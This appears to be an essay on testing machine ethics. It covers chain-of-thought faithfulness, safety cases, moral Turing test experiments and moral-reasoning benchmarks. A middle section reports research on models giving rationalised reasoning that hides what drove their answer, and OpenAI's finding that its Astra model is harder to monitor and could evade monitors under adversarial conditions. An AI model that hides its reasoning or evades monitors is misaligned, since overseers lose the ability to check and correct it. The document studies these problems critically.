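Designers could also put a verifiable program around a model that they can't verify. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) uses a "governor", a component that assesses a robot's options and leaves only the most ethical ones. A similar component could stop an assistant from making any payment over £100 without its user's approval, and engineers could prove that it worked without understanding the language model. A rule against deceiving customers would be much harder to enforce, because something has to recognise deception. In practice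 that would probably be another learned model, which nobody could verify either.

### Does written reasoning show the real process?

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text looks much like the justification that Arnold and Scheutz wanted, but it can serve as one only if it is faithful. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), quoting an earlier definition, explains that a faithful chain of thought accurately represents the reasoning behind the model's answer.

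The reasoning a model states is often not what produced its answer. In a common experiment, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a suggestion that a wrong answer is correct. Models frequently change their answer to match the hint and then give reasons that never mention it. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) takes such results to mean that the reasoning is sometimes a rationalisation of an answer the model had already reached. Fortnow's question to ChatGPT about its pronouns raised the same doubt.

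More encouragingly, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work from 2025 suggesting that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task well. It also cites evidence that models can keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. Written reasoning may therefore be less faithful on moral questions. A model may need written steps to multiply two large numbers, but it can probably say that robbing a pensioner is wrong without any. *Lie to Me* (2026), which surveys these studies, reports that faithfulness depends on the task and on how the reasoning is structured, as well as on the model.

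Researchers are therefore trying to measure the faithfulness of written reasoning more directly. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) examines whether the relevant information in the question reaches the answer through the written reasoning or bypasses it. The reasoning may contain everything needed to justify the answer even if the model never used it. *Position* (2026) describes a test close to Arnold and Scheutz's demand to know what a machine would have done otherwise. Researchers change the facts that the model called decisive and check whether its behaviour changes as its reasoning implies. For example, if a model says it would withhold the painkiller only because it can't reach the supervisor, they can give it the same case with a working connection.

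In September 2026 OpenAI published *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* for its newest flagship model. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI admits in the overview that monitorability is substantially lower than in GPT-5.6. Monitorability is how well a reader of the chain of thought can detect misbehaviour. This is a lower standard than faithfulness, since a reader might notice a bad plan even in an incomplete account. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that the decline appeared across most output lengths.

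OpenAI concludes that models like Astra could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. It adds that this rests largely on evaluations in which it instructed the model to evade them, and that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. The overview is therefore not evidence that Astra routinely hides its reasoning from users, but it does show that a newer model can be harder to check than an older one, even when its developer calls preserving this kind of monitoring a core goal. Gizmodo notes that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper describing the chain of thought as valuable but "fragile".

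Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried more about the precedent set by Astra's design than about Astra itself. The model reportedly uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more of its work without writing anything down. The experts feared that other companies would extend the technique until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry-wide standard on monitorability.

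### Looking inside, and making a case

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal computation directly, so they don't have to trust its written reasoning. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) translates internal states into representative words and follows how they change across layers while the model writes. It finds that faithfulness is reflected in how meaning moves through the network, rather than in any single layer. A method like this could warn people that an explanation doesn't match the process behind it. It still falls well short of what the model checker did for Ethan, because it proves nothing about answers that researchers haven't examined.

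A safety case can bring such partial evidence together. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from industries where failures can kill people, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers of the most advanced AI should also be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough. Dennis and her colleagues similarly offered their proofs as evidence to strengthen the case for certifying an aircraft.

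Suppose a company wants to release the chatbot that answers questions about warfarin. Its safety case might combine pharmacists' grades for several hundred answers, a separate program that blocks known dangerous combinations, and a monitor that checks the model's reasoning for signs of guesswork. The company would have to say how much each contributes to the argument. That would give Arnold and Scheutz some of the accountability they wanted, although nobody would have verified how the model decides. The company benefits from a favourable conclusion, so outsiders need enough access to challenge it. If the next version is harder to monitor, the company also has to revise the argument before releasing it.

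## How do people judge moral answers written by language models?

Someone who asks a chatbot whether to report a colleague can usually judge only the answer. When researchers hide the source of moral answers, people rate those from language models about as highly as those from other people, and sometimes slightly higher. They rate answers lower when they know or suspect that a machine wrote them. These experiments used models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, all now several generations old, so the results are mostly of historical interest.

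### Ten wrongs, two explanations each

Aharoni and colleagues ran what they believed was the first systematic trial of both the MTT, in which judges try to pick out the machine, and the cMTT, in which judges compare how moral two agents are. They recruited American adults to match the US population in age, gender and ethnicity. Of the 299 people who completed the survey, 286 remained after the researchers excluded those who failed checks of attention or comprehension.

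Participants read about ten acts. Five were moral transgressions, such as robbing a man at gunpoint or shooting a dog. The other five broke only a social convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral or eating with one's fingers in a restaurant. Each act came with two short explanations of why it was or wasn't wrong, one by a student and one by GPT-4.

The human explanations came from 68 undergraduates on an introductory philosophy course. Two trained raters chose the best ones, based partly on whether they gave a moral reason and partly on whether the raters agreed with them. The researchers used GPT-4's first answer to each question, without any such selection. They did not tell GPT-4 to pose as a human, but they did ask it to stay under 600 characters, because its earlier answers had been much longer than the students'. Its answers still averaged 405 characters, compared with 324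 for the students. The researchers also tidied the grammar in both sets of answers and cut phrases like "In my opinion", which had opened almost every GPT-4 answer.

In the robbery case, the student wrote that the man had hurt an innocent person and taken hard-earned money to feed his addiction. GPT-4 called the threat "a violation of the passerby's right to safety and personal autonomy" and added that spending the money on drugs would perpetuate a cycle of addiction. Both condemned the robbery, so anyone who preferred one answer was choosing between their explanations.

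### Rated higher and still recognised

Participants first compared the two answers on ten qualities, without knowing that a machine had written any of them. When the researchers then asked them to guess who had written the answers, only seven people suspected AI.

Aharoni and colleagues scored each quality by counting how many more times a participant favoured one source than the other across the ten pairs. Participants could also say they had no preference. The table gives the median score, and a positive score means participants favoured GPT-4 more often.

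| Quality | Median lead for GPT-4, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| More intelligent | 3 |
| More rational | 2 |
| Participant agrees with it more | 2 |
| More trustworthy | 1 |
| More virtuous | 1 |
| Written by a better person | 1 |
| Fairer | 1 |
| Less biased | 0 |
| Less emotional | 0 |
| More compassionate | 0 |

The seven leads are very unlikely to be due to chance, but most of them are small. A score of 1 for virtue means that a participant chose GPT-4 as the more virtuous one more time than they chose the student. GPT-4's biggest lead was in intelligence, which isn't a moral quality. The researchers report a large effect for overall quality, but their statistic mainly reflects how consistently participants preferred GPT-4, and to a lesser extent how much they preferred it.

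The researchers then told participants that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair, and asked them which one. Participants were right about 71 per cent of the time, averaged over the ten pairs. Their accuracy ranged from 82 per cent, for a case about trying on a shirt in a store, to 58 per cent, for one about starting a fire. The researchers had predicted that participants would do no better than guessing.

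GPT-4 therefore passed something like the cMTT and failed something like the MTT with the same ten answers. This result resembles the imaginary case in which 75 out of 100 judges recognised a machine by its kindness, except that nobody knows whether the judges recognised GPT-4 by its good qualities.

Aharoni and colleagues suggest that they may have been. The participants themselves most often cited word choice and length (70 per cent each), followed by how emotional (58 per cent) and how rational (48 per cent) the answers were. They gave these reasons only after learning that a machine had taken part, so they may have been guessing at what had tipped them off.

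The results give little support to the idea that participants recognised GPT-4 by the quality of its answers. They preferred its answers more strongly when it discussed moral transgressions, but recognised it slightly more often when it discussed conventions (73 per cent compared with 70). If better answers had revealed the machine, participants should have recognised it more often on moral transgressions. Ten pairs are too few to settle the matter, but style seems the simpler explanation. A reply in the same journal, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the high ratings to style as well.

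Whether people can identify a model's answers also depends on how researchers set up the test. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) report in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* that readers in a 2023 study by Howe and colleagues could not tell ChatGPT's ethical advice from that of professional columnists. Meincke and his co-authors suspect that Aharoni's participants did better because nobody had asked GPT-4 to write like a human expert.

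### Answers that people think a machine wrote

Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, asked people in the same sitting to identify the writer of an answer and to say whether they agreed with it. They collected their data in early 2024, using two GPT-3.5 models that were already old.

Thirty people and the two models answered 60 questions with a yes or no and a reason. Some questions, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer, had no moral content. Others were impersonal dilemmas, such as turning a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one, or personal dilemmas, such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop it. Then 230 new participants, mostly in Britain, each judged about 45 of the answers. They knew that some came from a machine, and they earned a few pence for each one they identified correctly.

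Participants correctly identified which answers came from a machine 64 per cent of the time with text-davinci-002 and 71 per cent with its successor, text-davinci-003. Both models tended to repeat the wording of the question. When asked whether it was appropriate to leave a man by the roadside to protect a car's leather upholstery, text-davinci-003 first answered that it was "not appropriate" and then restated the whole situation. Participants took the word "appropriate" as a sign of a machine, and they were usually right. They also looked for typing errors and the word "I", which were more common in people's answers.

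Participants agreed more with people about everyday choices and showed no reliable preference in impersonal dilemmas. They agreed more with the models in personal dilemmas, though text-davinci-003 was the only individual model with a reliable lead.

Even that lead may have little to do with moral reasoning. In personal dilemmas, text-davinci-003 answered no to sacrificing one person for others more often than the human respondents did. The agreement score counted both the decision and the reason, so a participant who thought it wrong to push anyone off a bridge would have agreed more often with the model because of its decisions alone.

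Participants also agreed less with answers they believed a machine had written, whoever had written them. This held for all three kinds of question when Garcia and colleagues combined the results for the two models. They call this an anti-AI bias and suggest that people favour their own group, in this case humans. In personal dilemmas, participants could prefer the machine's answers while attributing the ones they liked to people.

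The result doesn't show, though, whether women rejected an answer because they thought a machine wrote it, or thought a machine wrote it because they found it cold. Some evidence supports the second explanation. Participants tended to disagree with answers containing words like "lives" and "save", which suggest weighing harms against benefits. They also took such words as a sign of a machine, even though neither model was more willing than people to sacrifice one person for many.

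### The newspaper columnist

To find out whether the source of an answer changes people's opinions, researchers have to control what readers know about it. Meincke and colleagues did this with advice from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by New York University philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah.

In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) had already used the column to compare a model with an expert. In one study, 501 American adults rated moral explanations by a GPT model above those by other Americans. In the other, according to The Decoder, 900 people rated advice from Appiah and GPT-4o on 50 of the column's dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, but the ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

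The differences were small. Dillion and colleagues write that people rated GPT-4o only "slightly" higher. The subtitle of their preprint, *Large Language Models as Moral Experts?*, made the bolder claim that GPT-4o "outperforms" the ethicist. In the published title, they say that it rivals him in "perceived" moral expertise, which better describes what they measured.

GPT-4o may also have had an advantage. Meincke and colleagues point out that some of the columns appeared before its training cutoff, so its training data could have included Appiah's replies. They chose 20 dilemmas that the newspaper published after GPT-4's release, and they gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies so that it would write in a similar style.

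In a pilot study, readers who didn't know the source rated the two kinds of advice about equally useful. When they had to choose, they picked GPT-4's advice 57 per cent of the time. The pilot is unusual because it included academics and clergy, who might notice mistakes that other readers would miss. These experts picked GPT-4's advice in 55.5 per cent of their choices, but only 11 of them made this comparison, so the preference could easily be due to chance. MBA students picked it 51.3 per cent of the time.

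For the main experiment, the researchers randomly divided 642 people into three groups:

| What participants saw | Choices in favour of AI |
|---|---|
| The dilemma alone, before any advice | 27.4% |
| Both pieces of advice, with their sources | 46.8% |
| Both pieces of advice, without their sources | 53.7% |

Meincke and colleagues asked the first group whether they would prefer advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT, but asked the others which piece of advice was more useful. They acknowledge that this change in wording may account for some of the increase from 27 to 47 per cent. The increase may therefore overstate how much more willing people became to take advice from a machine after reading good advice.

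The difference between the two groups that saw the advice is much better evidence. Both groups read the same texts and answered the same question, but the second chose GPT-4 about seven percentage points less often than the third. The labels must explain this gap, apart from a small chance that it came from how people happened to be split between the groups. This shows that knowing the source can change people's opinion of the advice, and suggests that the bias is modest, at least once people can read the advice.

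In four dilemmas, including one about moving somebody's unattended belongings on a beach, people who had read the AI's advice favoured the AI less than the first group did, which had read no advice. The researchers noticed that Appiah had said plainly what to do in these cases, while GPT-4 had been more abstract. They also thought these dilemmas were less emotional than the others, which included one about infidelity.

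Taking the source of a moral answer into account isn't necessarily prejudice, as Maudlin argued about intelligence. Advice about a family quarrel depends partly on judgements the reader can't check, such as which details are important, so the adviser's record is relevant.

Meincke and colleagues suggest that an organisation could let people consider a machine's arguments before revealing where they came from, though they warn that this could be manipulative. The EU AI Act's disclosure rule would usually forbid this for a chatbot that talks directly to users.

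### Good advice or good writing?

In all these experiments, researchers measured what readers thought of an answer, and the readers might have been wrong. GPT-4 could not earn much credit for saying that robbery is wrong, because nearly everybody knows that, and the columnist's dilemmas have no agreed answers to check against.

Readers may also mistake good writing for good judgement. Meincke and colleagues concede that their participants judged the advice together with its writing style. Aharoni and colleagues say much the same and add that style and content can be hard to separate even in principle, because people work out what a writer means partly from word choice.

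Garcia and colleagues came closest to separating the effect of an answer's wording from the effect of its ideas. They had a GPT-3.5 model rewrite text-davinci-002's answers in simpler, shorter sentences with a few spelling mistakes, while keeping the same ideas. Participants found these versions harder to recognise, and they no longer agreed more with the machine in personal dilemmas. The researchers think the quality of the language had probably made the original answers more acceptable.

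That conclusion is doubtful. The rewritten answers came from text-davinci-002, which had no reliable lead even before the rewriting. Cutting an explanation to one or two short sentences can remove some of its reasoning as well as its polish. In the original answers, neither length nor typing errors predicted whether participants agreed. The experiment shows clearly that style affects whether people recognise a machine, but it does not show how much style affects their moral opinion of the answer.

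Other research gives reasons to distrust an answer that reads well. PsyPost describes a study in which language models showed a stronger omission bias than people do, meaning a preference for doing nothing over acting. The models also had a yes–no bias that people did not share: they favoured one of those words however the question was phrased. If a model leans towards "no", a man who asks whether he should tell his sister about their father's debts may be told no, and he may get the same answer if he asks whether he should keep quiet. Either answer could come with a sensible explanation, so he would have to ask both questions to discover the problem. Maier, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that compelling advice is not necessarily sounder advice.

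Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that merely relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' moral judgements. Aharoni's participants saw one answer from GPT-4 to each question, so they could not have noticed this kind of instability.

People would have a better chance of judging a moral answer in a conversation, because they could vary the case as Turing's examiner did with the sonnet. Aharoni and colleagues recommend adding a conversation, but experiments that include one don't always let participants question the moral answer. In a study described by PsyPost, participants first chatted with a bot, which was formal and efficient in one version. They then read a moral dilemma, and the bot gave an answer the researchers had written in advance. Such a study can show whether a chatbot's manner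 affects how much people trust it, but not whether its moral views would hold up under questioning.

Newer models may write better answers, and people may have become better at recognising them. Garcia and colleagues want others to repeat their work with GPT-5 and its successors. They expect the bias against machines to last longest, because they think it comes from how people see machines rather than from anything particular to GPT-3.5.

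### What Arnold and Scheutz got right

Arnold and Scheutz argued in 2016 that being indistinguishable from a person is the wrong standard for a moral machine, and the results support this view. Participants recognised GPT-4's answers as machine-written but still rated them as more virtuous than the students', so failing the Moral Turing Test did not mean its answers were worse. In Garcia's experiment, a model came closer to passing when its answers contained spelling mistakes, which do not make an answer morally better.

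They also argued that a machine can give good reasons without being able to act on them. These experiments test only the first half of that claim. They show that models can write moral explanations that people like, but participants never saw what a model would do. When participants said which answer came from the better person, they were guessing from a few sentences, without knowing how the students who wrote the human answers behaved either.

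Giving advice is a kind of action for a chatbot, so the comparisons with Appiah come closer to testing conduct. But the participants read about strangers' problems, and nobody followed the advice to see how it turned out.

Aharoni and colleagues took their ten acts from earlier research on whether criminal psychopaths can distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention. The psychopaths could, so the same ability in GPT-4 is little evidence of how it would behave. Participants rated GPT-4 highly for rationality but not for compassion, which reminded the researchers of the saying that psychopaths "know the words but not the music". This is only an analogy, and participants didn't rate GPT-4 as less compassionate than the students.

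Readers can't tell from an answer alone whether the stated reasons produced the verdict. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues ask whether models reason morally or "merely sound like they do". They used other models to classify more than 600 answers by the maturity of the reasoning, but those models had only the text to judge from, as a human reader would.

Some of Arnold and Scheutz's other arguments remain untested. They thought that posing as a human was deceitful, but Aharoni and colleagues never asked GPT-4 to do it. They also thought that one betrayal could discredit a long record of kindness. The study didn't test this because participants judged separate answers and never got to know any machine well enough for it to betray them.

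## How is moral deliberation tested without imitation?

Researchers can test a language model's moral deliberation by giving it a case, examining the reasons it offers, and then changing the case to see whether its answer changes too. The model does not have to pass for a person. Recent models do well on written cases, though researchers disagree about how well. Very few tests measure how a model behaves when it has to act rather than just comment.

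### Right answers and right reasons

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers et al., *Nature*, February 2026) distinguishes moral performance, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, the ability to produce them based on morally relevant considerations. Kant's shopkeeper, who gives correct change because it is good for business, performs well but isn't competent in this sense.

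The distinction matters if a hospital wants a model's help in allocating organs for transplant. The hospital can't test the model on every future patient, so it needs some reason to expect good answers about patients unlike those in the test. UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, quotes the paper's claim that competence is probably the best evidence for reliable performance at scale. Joshua May, a philosopher at the university and a co-author of the paper, told the site that people who talk of models' "moral expertise" presume an ability that nobody has tests for. He thinks current systems aren't morally competent but future ones might be.

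A model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it, an obstacle that Haas and her co-authors call the facsimile problem. Models learn from an enormous amount of moral writing, including the standard test questions and experts' comments on the answers. A model could therefore do well on those questions by repeating what it has read, just as a student could do well on a repeated exam by memorising last year's questions and the examiners' report.

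They therefore want new cases in which the familiar answer is wrong. In their example, a man donates sperm so that his son can have a child, which makes the baby the son's half-sibling. The case sounds like incest, but the donor and the mother are not blood relatives and do not have sex. A model fails if it condemns the donation "for reasons applicable to typical cases of incest", but it may still raise other concerns, such as what the family will tell the child.

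Another obstacle is that a single case involves many considerations, whose importance depends on the context. The last obstacle is moral pluralism, meaning that acceptable answers vary between cultures and between areas of life such as medicine and business. Haas and colleagues think models should be able to work with several sets of moral beliefs and values, especially if most applications end up using the same few commercial models. According to UAB Reporter, they don't think a clever test can solve this problem, and suggest a global effort to write evaluations for particular cultures. Somebody would still have to decide which answers each culture accepts, even though people within a culture disagree.

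### Changing one detail

Haas and her co-authors recommend a mixture of adversarial tests, which try to make an imitator fail, and confirmatory tests, which look for positive evidence of competence. Testers can look for both kinds of evidence by changing one detail of a case at a time. Suppose a man tells his wife that he is working late, and a model has to say whether the lie was wrong:

| Where he really was | What has changed | What a competent model should do |
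|---|---|---|
| Gambling, on Monday | – | Say that the lie was wrong |
| Planning her surprise party, on Monday | His reason for lying, which is relevant | Judge the lie much less harshly, because of the party |
| Gambling, on Tuesday | The day, which is irrelevant | Give the same answer as for Monday |

A model that condemns all three lies may only be repeating that lying is wrong. If it excuses the gambler on Tuesday, an irrelevant detail is affecting its answer. One set of three is weak evidence, but a model that judges hundreds of unfamiliar sets correctly is probably responding to the morally relevant considerations.

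The sperm donation case can be varied in the same way. *Moral evaluations*, a Stanford lecture by Moore and Gottlieb, compares two versions. In one, the father insists on having sex with his son's wife and asks her to keep it secret. In the other, he donates through a licensed clinic, and everyone involved knows and consents. A model that gives the two versions the same verdict has failed to account for consent, secrecy or both.

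Testers should also change the wording and format of a question. Haas and her co-authors cite research in which models gave opposite answers to the same question, depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words. Testers can also argue with the model's answer, because a model may abandon a good answer as soon as the user objects. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right.

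This resembles the questioning in Turing's viva voce. Unlike asking for an explanation, comparing verdicts doesn't require the tester to trust the model's account of its reasons. But the tester has to decide beforehand which details matter, and that can be hard. Even the day of the week becomes relevant if the man promised on Tuesday morning never to lie again.

### What matching verdicts leaves out

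Most earlier tests measured only whether a model reached the same verdict as people. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested language models' moral abilities. All but one required verdicts, and 52 compared the models' judgements with a reference standard, such as the opinions of experts or a crowd. Only 33 required the models to justify their verdicts.

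Matching people's verdicts is a strange measure of moral skill. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) compares it to judging a system's mathematics by how well it predicts people's answers. A system that predicted those answers perfectly would repeat common mistakes, such as saying that multiplication always makes a number bigger. Moral dilemmas often have no single right answer, but only ten of the surveyed papers assessed whether a verdict was reasonable, regardless of whether it agreed with a particular standard.

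Snoswell and colleagues also found that almost every paper supplied cases in which someone had already picked out the morally relevant facts. Only one made the model find them in a raw stream of information. Only three tested whether a model could tell that it needed to know more before judging, which is a serious gap in testing chatbots that give advice. The man on warfarin needs a chatbot that asks what else he takes, and a test of complete cases with fixed answers can't show whether it will ask.

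### Finding what matters

A ready-made scenario makes a model look better at moral deliberation than it is, because the scenario's author has already picked out the morally relevant details. People who come across someone injured in the street notice the injury and ignore the lighting and the day of the week. A scenario that includes only a bleeding stranger and a meeting you are late for does not test whether a model can do this, because it has no irrelevant details.

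Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments to find out how much difference this makes. They gave six language models and some ordinary people the same five tasks for each scenario:

1. List the morally relevant features.
2. Say how important each one is.
3. Explain why it matters.
4. Combine these reasons into an overall judgement.
5. Say what further information would help.

The first experiment used 12 scenarios from published research. Twenty-two people recruited through Prolific responded to them, and the best human response to each scenario was kept. Then 590 other people compared responses in pairs, without knowing who or what had written them, and chose the better one on each task. No model did significantly worse than the human respondents on any of the five tasks, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four.

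For the second experiment, the researchers used stories from an unpublished collection. They had GPT-4o remove morally loaded language from 30 of them, and a moral philosopher chose the best 12. The relevant facts were now mixed with irrelevant ones. The researchers also added a new group of respondents, professional philosophers who specialised in ethics, and recruited 586 new judges.

The table shows how often judges would prefer each respondent's list of relevant features to an ordinary person's. The percentages are converted from the study's statistical estimates, and 50 per cent would be a tie.

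| Respondent | Published scenarios | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No reliable difference |
| GPT-o1 | 56% | No reliable difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No reliable difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
| Philosophers | – | No reliable difference |

Claude and Gemini also did worse than ordinary people at weighing the features in the new scenarios. No model was reliably better or worse than people at explaining why features mattered or at reaching a conclusion. Gemini did better than people at identifying what other information it would need.

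Kilov and colleagues call the result a striking reversal. That describes Claude well, but three of the six models did no worse than people in the second experiment. The cause of the decline is also unclear. The new scenarios contained more irrelevant detail, but they also had fewer loaded words and could not have appeared in the models' training data. Any of these changes might have hurt the models, and 12 scenarios are too few to separate their effects.

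The philosophers' result may mean that training in ethics doesn't help with everyday dilemmas, or that the judges couldn't recognise a better analysis. If they couldn't recognise one, their low opinion of Claude's lists is weaker evidence too. The researchers acknowledge that style may have influenced the judges, which is also a problem in experiments where the public rates moral answers.

Seth Lazar, who co-wrote this study, has since reported a different result in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* The test used 1,000 cases, which his group selected from more than 4,000 computer-generated ones. Models listed the relevant features of each case, then did so again with distracting material around it, such as an unrelated chat. The two lists largely matched, except for one very small model that the distractions threw off completely. Lazar concludes that models "see right through the noise",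 though he adds that the test may not be sensitive enough.

This larger study is better evidence about distraction, but it measures whether a model's list stays the same, so a model that overlooks the patient both times would still do well. A stable list also doesn't guarantee a stable verdict, because something else might still sway a model that notices the right facts. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) cites research which found that irrelevant emotional details could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent, even in fairly clear cases.

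A written case also leaves out most of what a person would see. Lazar's group has therefore labelled 190 clips of first-person video, in which much of what the camera records is morally irrelevant. Lazar doesn't yet draw firm conclusions from them.

### Marking the reasoning

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 1,000 moral dilemmas for which experts decided in advance what good reasoning should contain. In 59 per cent of them, the model advises a person, for instance on whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend has made as a kindness. In the rest, the model itself must decide what to do. For example, a research agent might be able to get scarce medicine to sick children by bending the reporting rules.

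The researchers recruited 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy to write a scoring rubric for each case. Each rubric has at least 20 criteria, and the rubrics contain 23,018 criteria in total. The expert weights each criterion from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically harmful). A second expert then reviews the rubric.

Suppose the case is the man who refuses his heart tablets, and the rubric has only four criteria:

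- recognises his right to refuse treatment (+3);
- considers the danger to his health (+2);
- suggests asking why he refuses (+1);
- recommends hiding the tablets in his food (−3).

The weights add up to 9 if we ignore the minus sign. A model that mentions his right to refuse, suggests asking him why and avoids the bad advice earns 3 + 1 + 3 = 7 points, or 78 per cent. If it makes the same two suggestions but recommends hiding the tablets, it earns 4 points, or 44 per cent.

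This approach doesn't require a single correct verdict. To check that the rubrics were fair to both sides, Chiu and colleagues had experts write good arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases. The two sets of arguments scored about the same. Another language model marks the answers, because there are too many for people to mark easily. It agreed reasonably well with human experts, but it made enough mistakes that small differences between models' scores mean little.

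The main results come from 14 reasoning models from 2025, which are now well behind the best models. Chiu and colleagues graded the models' chains of thought, which they call thinking traces. The table shows the share of criteria each trace satisfied, by type.

| What the criteria cover | Average | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying relevant considerations | 52.7% | 32.1% | 69.1% |
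| Reasoning clearly | 53.6% | 32.1% | 71.0% |
| Weighing considerations logically | 47.9% | 26.9% | 65.1% |
| Giving helpful guidance | 50.1% | 27.0% | 71.1% |
| Avoiding harmful advice | 81.1% | 72.0% | 85.5% |

(The paper's text gives lower averages for logic and harmlessness, 41.5 and 77.5 per cent, but these don't match its figures for individual models.)

The models were much better at avoiding harmful advice than at weighing one consideration against another. Part of the high score for harmlessness may be easy to earn, because a model gets credit for each fault it avoids. In one weak trace, Claude Opus 4.1 said it should provide a balanced analysis using several ethical frameworks, but offered no concrete way forward. Skill in mathematics or programming did not predict a model's score, and the largest model in a family was often not the best.

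Chiu and colleagues also took 150 scenarios from the same sources and had experts write a rubric for each based on a single ethical theory, to test whether models could reason within that theory when asked. Models averaged about 65 per cent for both Kant's theory and Bentham's utilitarianism, and 58 per cent for Aristotle's virtue ethics. This gap is a concern for pluralism, since a user who asks for an Aristotelian analysis may get a poorer one than a user who asks for a Kantian analysis.

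A thinking trace is a poor basis for assessment because a model writes it to reach an answer, not to impress an examiner. For some commercial models, the researchers could see only a summary of the trace. This can greatly affect a model's marks. Gemini 2.5 Pro's traces got some of the lowest marks in the study, but the model came top when Zhu and Lazar later marked 13 models' open-ended responses against the same rubrics.

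### Are the rubrics too strict?

In June 2026 Zhu and Lazar challenged the pessimistic reading of MoReBench, arguing that an answer can leave out a consideration the model can identify. A useful reply to someone who asks whether to eat a friend's cooking may mention three points where the rubric lists twenty.

They therefore gave models the experts' task of writing a rubric. On a sample of 100 cases, Claude Opus 4.6's rubrics covered 89.0 per cent of what the experts' rubrics contained, whereas its open-ended responses scored 70.9 per cent. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 88.0 and 68.2 per cent. This is good evidence that the models could identify more of what the experts looked for than their open-ended responses included.

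It is weaker evidence that they can deliberate. Listing everything that might matter is easier than deciding what matters most. LLaMA 3.2 3B, a tiny model by current standards, covered 81.2 per cent of the experts' rubrics, although its open-ended responses scored only 54.4. If a model that small nearly matches the best ones, the task probably doesn't require much moral skill.

Across 100 cases and 11 models, Zhu and Lazar also counted 5,748 points that appeared only in the models' rubrics and 2,542 that appeared only in the experts'. They had chosen the cases in which the experts' rubrics seemed to add most, so the comparison favoured the humans. But nearly two-thirds of the models' lead came from points about practical wisdom or framing, such as suggesting actionable steps or presenting both sides fairly. The experts had slightly more to add about consequences, harms and benefits. Zhu and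 Lazar concede that some of the models' extra points may not count as moral considerations.

Their most important objection is that the experts broke the benchmark's rules. Each criterion was supposed to cover one point and to reflect what most good answers would include. Many combined several demands, for example that a solution be both suitable and humane, so a model could make the main point and still get no credit. GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 public criteria and proposed rewrites for those that were too specific, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the proposals. Together they changed 44 per cent of the criteria. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3 per cent.

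Some of that rise surely comes from correcting unfair marking, but making a criterion more general also makes it easier to satisfy. Suppose a criterion requires a model to explain how the man's confusion affects his right to refuse his tablets, and the new version requires it only to consider that right. A passing mention could then earn credit that was meant for deliberation. After the changes, the small Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 per cent and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. Zhu and Lazar take this as a sign that even small models can organise moral considerations well. The scores could equally mean that the revised test is too easy and doesn't distinguish good reasoning from mediocre reasoning. The two models that revised the criteria were also among those whose scores rose, which adds to the doubt.

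Zhu and Lazar are right that a score of 60 or 70 per cent is hard to interpret without a human score on the same task. Chiu and colleagues marked some arguments written by experts, but only to check the rubrics on 30 cases. Zhu and Lazar limit their claim to structured dilemmas, and say that marking against a rubric can't establish whether a recommendation follows from the reasoning before it. Their evidence undermines the claim that models are bad at moral reasoning, but it doesn't show that models are as good as philosophers.

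### From judging to acting

These tests avoid several of the faults that Arnold and Scheutz found in the moral Turing test. A model doesn't have to pass as human, so it needn't invent a sister or a broken promise. It doesn't fail if its answer includes something no person would have noticed, though a rubric may not give it credit. The tests assess its reasons as well as its verdict. Changing one detail of a case also partly shows what a machine would have done if the case had been different, which Arnold and Scheutz wanted people to be able to establish.

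Testers see only what the model writes, and the reasons it states may not be the ones that produced its answer. MoReBench does little to ease this concern, because the link between better thinking traces and better final answers was weak enough to be due to chance, even after the researchers adjusted for length. Without that adjustment, the link almost disappeared.

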